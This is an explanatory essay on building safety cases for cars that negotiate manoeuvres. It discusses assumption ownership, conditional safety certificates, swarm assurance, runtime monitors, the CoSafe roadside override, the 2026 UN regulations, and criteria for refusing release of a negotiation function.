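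Safety cases have no standard structure, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) notes that the automated driving field lacks explicit requirements for writing them. The paper distinguishes arguments about the product from arguments about the process behind it. "C leaves a gap of 51 metres" is about the product, and "two qualified engineers reviewed the calculation" is about the process. A release decision needs both, but evidence of a careful process can't compensate for a gap that is too short.

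### A safety case for the lane change

The claim could be that, on dry motorways, fewer than one in a million negotiated lane changes between A and C lead to a collision. The argument is that A enters only while C is holding a long enough gap, and that C keeps the gap open until A is clear. The evidence is the model checker's results, the gap calculation, the tests that compare the code with the model, and the trials. All of this depends on assumptions, and each needs a check and an owner who must act if the assumption turns out to be false.

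| Assumption | Check before release | Check on the road | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| C can brake at 6 m/s² | Track tests with a full load and worn tyres | C compares its load and the road's grip with the tested range | C's maker |
| C's brakes act within 0.5 s | Track tests with cold, hot and wet brakes | C records the delay whenever it brakes | C's maker |
| A changes lanes within 4 s | Track tests with a full load | A monitors its progress, and C monitors A's position | A's maker |
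| The clocks differ by at most 0.1 s | Tests without satellite reception | Each car estimates its own clock error | Each maker, for up to 0.05 s |
| The support message arrives within 0.3 s | Radio tests in dense traffic | A compares the time in the message with its clock | A's maker |
| Both cars count the 6 s from the time in the message | Both makers run their software against one shared model | The cars exchange the version number of that model | A joint test body |
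| C puts its promise before a roadside order | Tests with conflicting instructions | C reports any conflicting order to A | The body that writes the standard |

Neither maker alone controls the difference between their two clocks, so no one owns the assumption about clock error until the makers divide the 0.1 seconds between them. No single maker can own the assumptions in the last two rows, because each concerns how two companies' programs work together.

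Assumptions can also depend on each other. A late support message only delays A, unless A's program counts from when the message arrives. So engineers who change one row have to reread the others.

### What each car has to trust in the other

A's maker can test its own brakes but can't inspect C's software. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, consider this a greater obstacle than unreliable radio. Engineers know how to design around a poor channel, but they have no adequate way to determine what another manufacturer's machine can guarantee.

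In its 2025 report, 5GAA proposes "mutual trust" as a remedy. The receiver of a message should be able to judge the quality of its content. For this it needs to know what the data is for, how accurate it has to be, and how the sender's maker designed, built and maintains the system that produced it. For a coordinated manoeuvre, 5GAA lists five things that have to be trustworthy in both vehicles:

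- their capabilities, such as how hard C can brake
- whatever calculates the timing, such as when the gap will open
- whatever calculates the position
- whatever processes the data, such as the program that decides whether the gap is long enough
- whatever coordinates the two vehicles

5GAA expects that sending all the supporting information would overload the radio channel, threaten privacy, create liability and reveal trade secrets, so it sorts the information by how quickly it changes. Sensor capabilities and quality levels stay the same, so the body that approves new vehicle types could check them and issue a certificate, which the car would present to others. The conditions in which a system is designed to work change slowly, and position and speed change all the time, so the car would have to send these itself.

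Trust also depends on what the receiver uses the data for. A sensor for adaptive cruise control may have blind spots to the side that don't matter for following the car ahead, but could endanger another car that uses the same data to stay in its lane. A certificate that only rates the sensor as good wouldn't show this.

The proposal protects less well against misunderstandings. Even if C's timing calculation is accurate, certified and honestly reported, A could still misinterpret the time in the message. A description of C's internal states would help, but it is a trade secret that makers are unlikely to share.

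### Guarantees with conditions

Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), which Schneider and Trapp set out in a 2013 journal article, state what a machine guarantees and under which conditions. Each certificate contains several possible guarantees. A guarantee depends on demands that other machines must meet and on runtime evidence that the machine collects itself, such as a temperature reading. "And" and "or" rules combine these conditions.

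Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, use the example of a baler that steers the tractor pulling it. Makers previously analysed particular pairs of tractors and balers in advance, but doing this for every combination is impractical. One danger is that the tractor starts moving by itself while bystanders are near. The baler's certificate therefore has three levels. A strong enough guarantee from the tractor allows full automation, and a weaker one allows it only in certain areas. Otherwise, the baler may not steer the tractor or start it from a standstill.

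For the lane change, C's certificate could look like this:

| C guarantees | If C's sensors confirm | Gap A needs if C is still at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Braking at 6 m/s² or more | A dry road and a normal load | 51 m |
| Braking at 5 m/s² or more | A wet road or a full load, within the tested range | 66 m |
| Nothing about braking | Neither | A does not enter |

This is safer than one fixed figure because C loses the stronger guarantee as soon as it starts to rain. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a guide to the method, describes two separate checks. When machines form a group, software first checks whether their certificates are compatible in principle. During operation, a monitor in each machine keeps checking which guarantees currently hold and sends the result to the others.

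The monitor uses a majority of recent readings so that a single bad one doesn't cancel a guarantee, but this delays its reaction. If it samples every 100 milliseconds and needs two bad readings out of three, C could travel about 6 metres before the monitor reacts.

A lane change also fits the method less well than a baler does. The compatibility check arranges the machines in a hierarchy without loops, but A and C make demands on each other. C guarantees a gap if A finishes in 4 seconds, and A guarantees to finish in that time if C holds the gap. In Fraunhofer IESE's procedure, neither car could join first, because its demand would still be unmet. Schneider, Reich and colleagues propose that one machine organise the cooperation and take responsibility for its safety while it lasts. One solution is for A to take that role and for C to monitor A's progress with its own sensors instead of demanding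 a guarantee.

It is also unclear what should happen when a guarantee lapses partway through an operation. A baler can stop, but if C reaches an icy patch while A is straddling the lanes, A can't undo its decision to enter. C's certificate would need a minimum guarantee that holds however conditions change, for example that C will not accelerate until A is clear.

The two proposals differ in who certifies and what the machines check:

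| | 5GAA's mutual trust | Conditional safety certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | The body that approves the vehicle type | Safety experts, an independent organisation or an authority, after a manual check of the safety argument |
| What the cars check live | The quality of changing data, and whether the sender is within its intended conditions | Which demands and conditions hold, and therefore which guarantee applies |
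| After a software update | The sender announces changes to its trust-related properties | The maker builds a new certificate, and the cars repeat the compatibility check |

The software update is the hardest case for both approaches. Under 5GAA's scheme, an update that affects a certified property would presumably require a new certificate, which could take much longer than the update. With ConSerts, the maker fixes the certificate's structure when it builds the software, so the cars can at least detect that C now has a different certificate. But the new certificate is only as reliable as the manual check behind it. Until someone has completed that check, C should refuse requests and A should treat C like a car without a radio.

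The schemes could also work together. An approval body could certify C's braking tests, and a conditional certificate could specify when their results apply.

### AERoS: assurance for a whole group

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts from the behaviour of the group, whereas certificates start from single machines and are used to check whether they fit together. It adapts existing guidance on machine learning into a six-stage process for robot swarms, and each stage contributes part of the safety case. Its example is the cloakroom where the robots kept wandering in front of the fire exit.

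1. **Scope:** Engineers describe the robots, the surroundings and the expected group behaviour, and identify hazards of the whole swarm, such as blocked paths.
2. **Safety requirements:** They turn the hazards into measurable limits. For example, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time, and fewer than five may request help from a trained person at once.
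3. **Data:** They specify what each robot can sense and receive, which might only be messages from robots within 5 metres, and how to test the swarm.
4. **Behaviour:** They design rules for the individual robots that should produce the desired group behaviour, and test how well the swarm does its job.
5. **Verification:** They check the rules against the safety requirements using simulation, formal models or real robots.
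6. **Deployment:** They record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, then try the swarm in realistic conditions with a way to shut down all the robots.

The second stage is the most useful for road vehicles, because limits for the group reveal problems that limits for one machine don't. In the invented blackout, each of the 320 stopped cars was following a sensible rule, but a limit of 10% of the fleet would have allowed only 80 to be stationary. The process includes limits during faults as well as normal operation.

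At least one of the sample requirements is impractical to test. One requirement allows less than one hard collision a day, and another allows that rate to rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. At one collision a day, a 0.1% rise is one extra collision in 1,000 days, so engineers could not measure it directly before release.

Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet worked through the entire process for any single system. AERoS also seems to assume that one team can choose the rules for every robot, which is possible in a cloakroom or a warehouse but not on a motorway.

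### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions of the safety analysis still hold. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) gives the example of a platoon whose vehicles use machine learning to perceive their surroundings. Checks at design time can't adapt to unfamiliar conditions, so the vehicles need to detect when their sensor data differs from the training data and then respond safely.

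A monitor can sometimes allow a manoeuvre with an earlier start deadline instead of stopping it. Suppose A's monitor estimates that the clocks could differ by 0.3 seconds rather than 0.1. A can still enter, but it must start within 1.7 seconds of the grant instead of 1.9. If the possible difference reaches 2 seconds, no time is left and A has to wait.

Some assumptions are hard to monitor. C rarely brakes as hard as it can, so it has few chances to measure its maximum braking. It has to estimate that maximum from its load, the temperature and small losses of grip, and those estimates need testing too.

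Monitors can also react to each other. *Rethinking Safety in Autonomous Ecosystems* (Halasz and Buhnova, 2022) describes a fast car that is about to overtake a slower one. The slower car misclassifies this as dangerous and speeds up to avoid a collision. The faster car's safety mechanism classifies that as dangerous and slows the car down. Both cars then return to their original speeds, and the cycle repeats. Each monitor works as designed, but neither car completes its manoeuvre. Engineers should therefore test monitors together, including those from different makers.

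Monitoring a whole fleet provides evidence that trials cannot. A million cars that each make ten negotiated lane changes a day would complete three million in about seven hours, but if the failure rate is too high, the public would be exposed to it during those hours. Starting with a thousand cars would take 300 days but give engineers time to stop the release after the first unexplained event.

To find a misunderstanding, the makers need the records of both cars. If A and C count the 6 seconds from different moments, each car will appear from its own log to have kept the agreement. The makers would have to match their logs using the manoeuvre's identifier and compare the times, and they should agree before release to do this.

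### CoSafe: a monitor by the road

CoSafe, the roadside system that Wang and colleagues developed, monitors several cars together and can override their plans. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. Each car sends the roadside unit its position, heading, speed and planned path, along with a processed version of what its sensors detect.
2. The unit combines this with data from its own sensors and predicts how everyone will move over the next 3 seconds.
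3. It checks for four hazards. A collision hazard exists if two road users' predicted positions overlap, with a safety margin added. A stop-signal hazard exists if a car is going to pass a red light or stop sign without stopping. A deadlock is a circle of stopped cars that block each other, and a stall is a car that has stopped without a valid reason and isn't waiting for anyone.
4. For each car it judges unsafe, it generates several possible paths and adds the option of braking. It then searches for the combination with the lowest cost in which the paths don't conflict, where cost reflects deviation from the car's route and closeness to others. It remembers who has to yield, so that two cars don't keep swapping places.
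5. The unsafe cars follow the paths they receive. All other cars carry on with their own plans.

To detect a deadlock, the unit needs a stopped car's intended path, but the car's current plan may only be to stand still. CoSafe therefore uses the car's planned path from just before it stopped.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 46 simulated routes with seven driving systems. Total safety violations fell by 87.80%, from 492 to 60. Two of the driving systems, UniAD and VAD, accounted for 303 of the original violations; the combined total for the other five fell by 82%. The driving score rose by an average of 70.03%, but individual gains ranged from 14% to 165%. In a mixed fleet of three driving systems, which is closer to real traffic, violations fell from 79 to 17.

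The unit achieved an F3 score of 0.930 for recognising unsafe cars. F3 gives much more weight to catching real hazards than to avoiding false alarms. On average, it intervened before 94% of violations, and about one intervention in six was unnecessary. A cycle with an intervention took about 80 milliseconds, less than half the planning time of the fastest driving system.

### Testing CoSafe's premises

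The design assumes that the unit perceives the scene accurately. When the researchers switched off the data from the cars, so that the unit had only its own sensors, collisions rose from 2 to 14 when the cars used the driving system TCP. The design also assumes that the cars report their positions correctly. After the unit has matched a car with an object it detects, it uses the position the car reports, so a false report could give it the wrong position. The cars also don't report how hard they can brake, so a fully loaded C might be unable to follow the path it receives.

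All seven driving systems used the same software to process sensor data for the unit. This made the comparison fair, but it meant the experiment didn't test whether data from rival makers would be compatible.

Another assumption is that the radio works. The driving system TCP had 34 violations without CoSafe. With CoSafe, it had 3 when the radio worked perfectly, 8 when 30% of the unit's messages were lost, and 12 when messages arrived half a second late. CoSafe still helped when the link was poor, but the tests covered only this driving system and disturbed only messages to the cars, not from them. A car that receives no path follows its original plan, which the unit judged unsafe. If two cars need new paths and only one receives its message, their movements may conflict.

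Makers also have to accept the override, which belongs to Class D (prescriptive cooperation) in SAE's scheme. The maker of car C would be letting another organisation's software steer its car at the most dangerous moments, so it would have reason to demand a safety case for the roadside unit and a clear rule on who is liable if the override causes a crash.

### Hazards created by the override

An override can make traffic more dangerous even if it targets the right cars. Wang and colleagues tried a version that detected hazards in the same way but chose the best path for each car separately. This led to 82 collisions, compared with 21 without any override. Something similar could happen if two roadside units with overlapping areas, or a roadside unit and a fleet server, each controlled some of the cars. In another version, the unit did not check for deadlocks and stalls, and deadlocks rose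 from 4 without any override to 9.

The override can also break an agreement. Suppose A has started to enter the lane when the unit classifies C as unsafe because of a truck behind it. A still has a promise from a car that no longer controls its own movements. The unit accounts for only the next 3 seconds of A's planned path, but the lane change takes 4. It repeats the check every quarter of a second and will probably detect the conflict, but by then hard braking may be the only option left.

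One of the seven driving systems, CoLMDriver, negotiates. CoSafe reduced its collisions from 18 to 6, but 28% of the interventions were unnecessary, the highest share for any of the systems. CoSafe may have misjudged what the cars had agreed. CoLMDriver may also have had few violations to begin with, so that false alarms made up a larger share of the interventions. The experiment should have counted how many agreements the interventions broke.

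To reduce this risk, the unit should receive the cars' agreements and include them in its search, and an overridden car should immediately notify its partners that its promises may no longer hold.

If the search finds nothing better, CoSafe makes all the unsafe cars brake, even when braking is predicted to lead to a collision with another vehicle. In a city, this often brings the cars to a standstill instead of a crash, but on a motorway a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. CoSafe also cannot make a car reverse, so it could have detected a standoff like the one in Austin but could not have resolved it if one of the cars had to back up.

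### What the rules require

The United Nations rules of June 2026 consist of two texts. One is a global technical regulation developed jointly by China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The other, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, sets uniform rules for approving vehicles with automated driving systems, including cars, buses and trucks. The rules start in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

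A manufacturer's safety management system must cover the product's whole life and pass an audit, UN News reports. The safety case must show that the driving system can perform the entire driving task safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, which mentions no separate requirement for agreements between vehicles. A maker whose cars negotiate would presumably have to cover those agreements in its own safety case. But there are some assumptions that no single maker can take responsibility for.

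China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, Xinhua reports.

Technical standards offer limited help. The two main car safety standards focus on a single vehicle, and the standards for the messages vehicles use to coordinate manoeuvres are still immature. *When Cooperation Should End*, from June 2026, cites ETSI's standard as draft version 0.0.9. For robots, Abeywickrama and colleagues found in 2023 that the main ISO safety standards covered individual machines but not hazards that arise in a swarm. Schneider, Reich and colleagues concluded that current standards give too little guidance on cooperative automated systems. A company can therefore comply with these standards without having shown that its cars negotiate safely with a competitor's.

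### Grounds for refusing release

Refusing to release a negotiation function costs little compared with refusing to release a car. Without it, A can still change lanes when a large enough gap appears, and it only loses time. The people who decide can therefore afford to be strict. They should refuse release if any of the following applies:

- An assumption has no owner, or its owner can't check it and has added no margin for error.
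- A is safe only if C keeps its promise, and A has no way to complete or abandon the manoeuvre if C does not.
- Two authorities can give a car instructions, and the makers have not agreed which one takes precedence.
- The simulation and the track trials disagree, and nobody has explained why.
- The claimed failure rate is lower than the number of clean runs can support under the 3/*n* bound.
- The fleet failed its overload tests, or its fallback is safe for one car but not for a hundred.
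- Nobody can switch the function off across the fleet within hours of discovering a fault.

Some problems affect only certain partners. If A's maker has tested its software with C's current version but not with the next one, it can release the function with a list of approved versions. After C's overnight update, A would find that C's new version isn't on the list and wait for a gap without asking.
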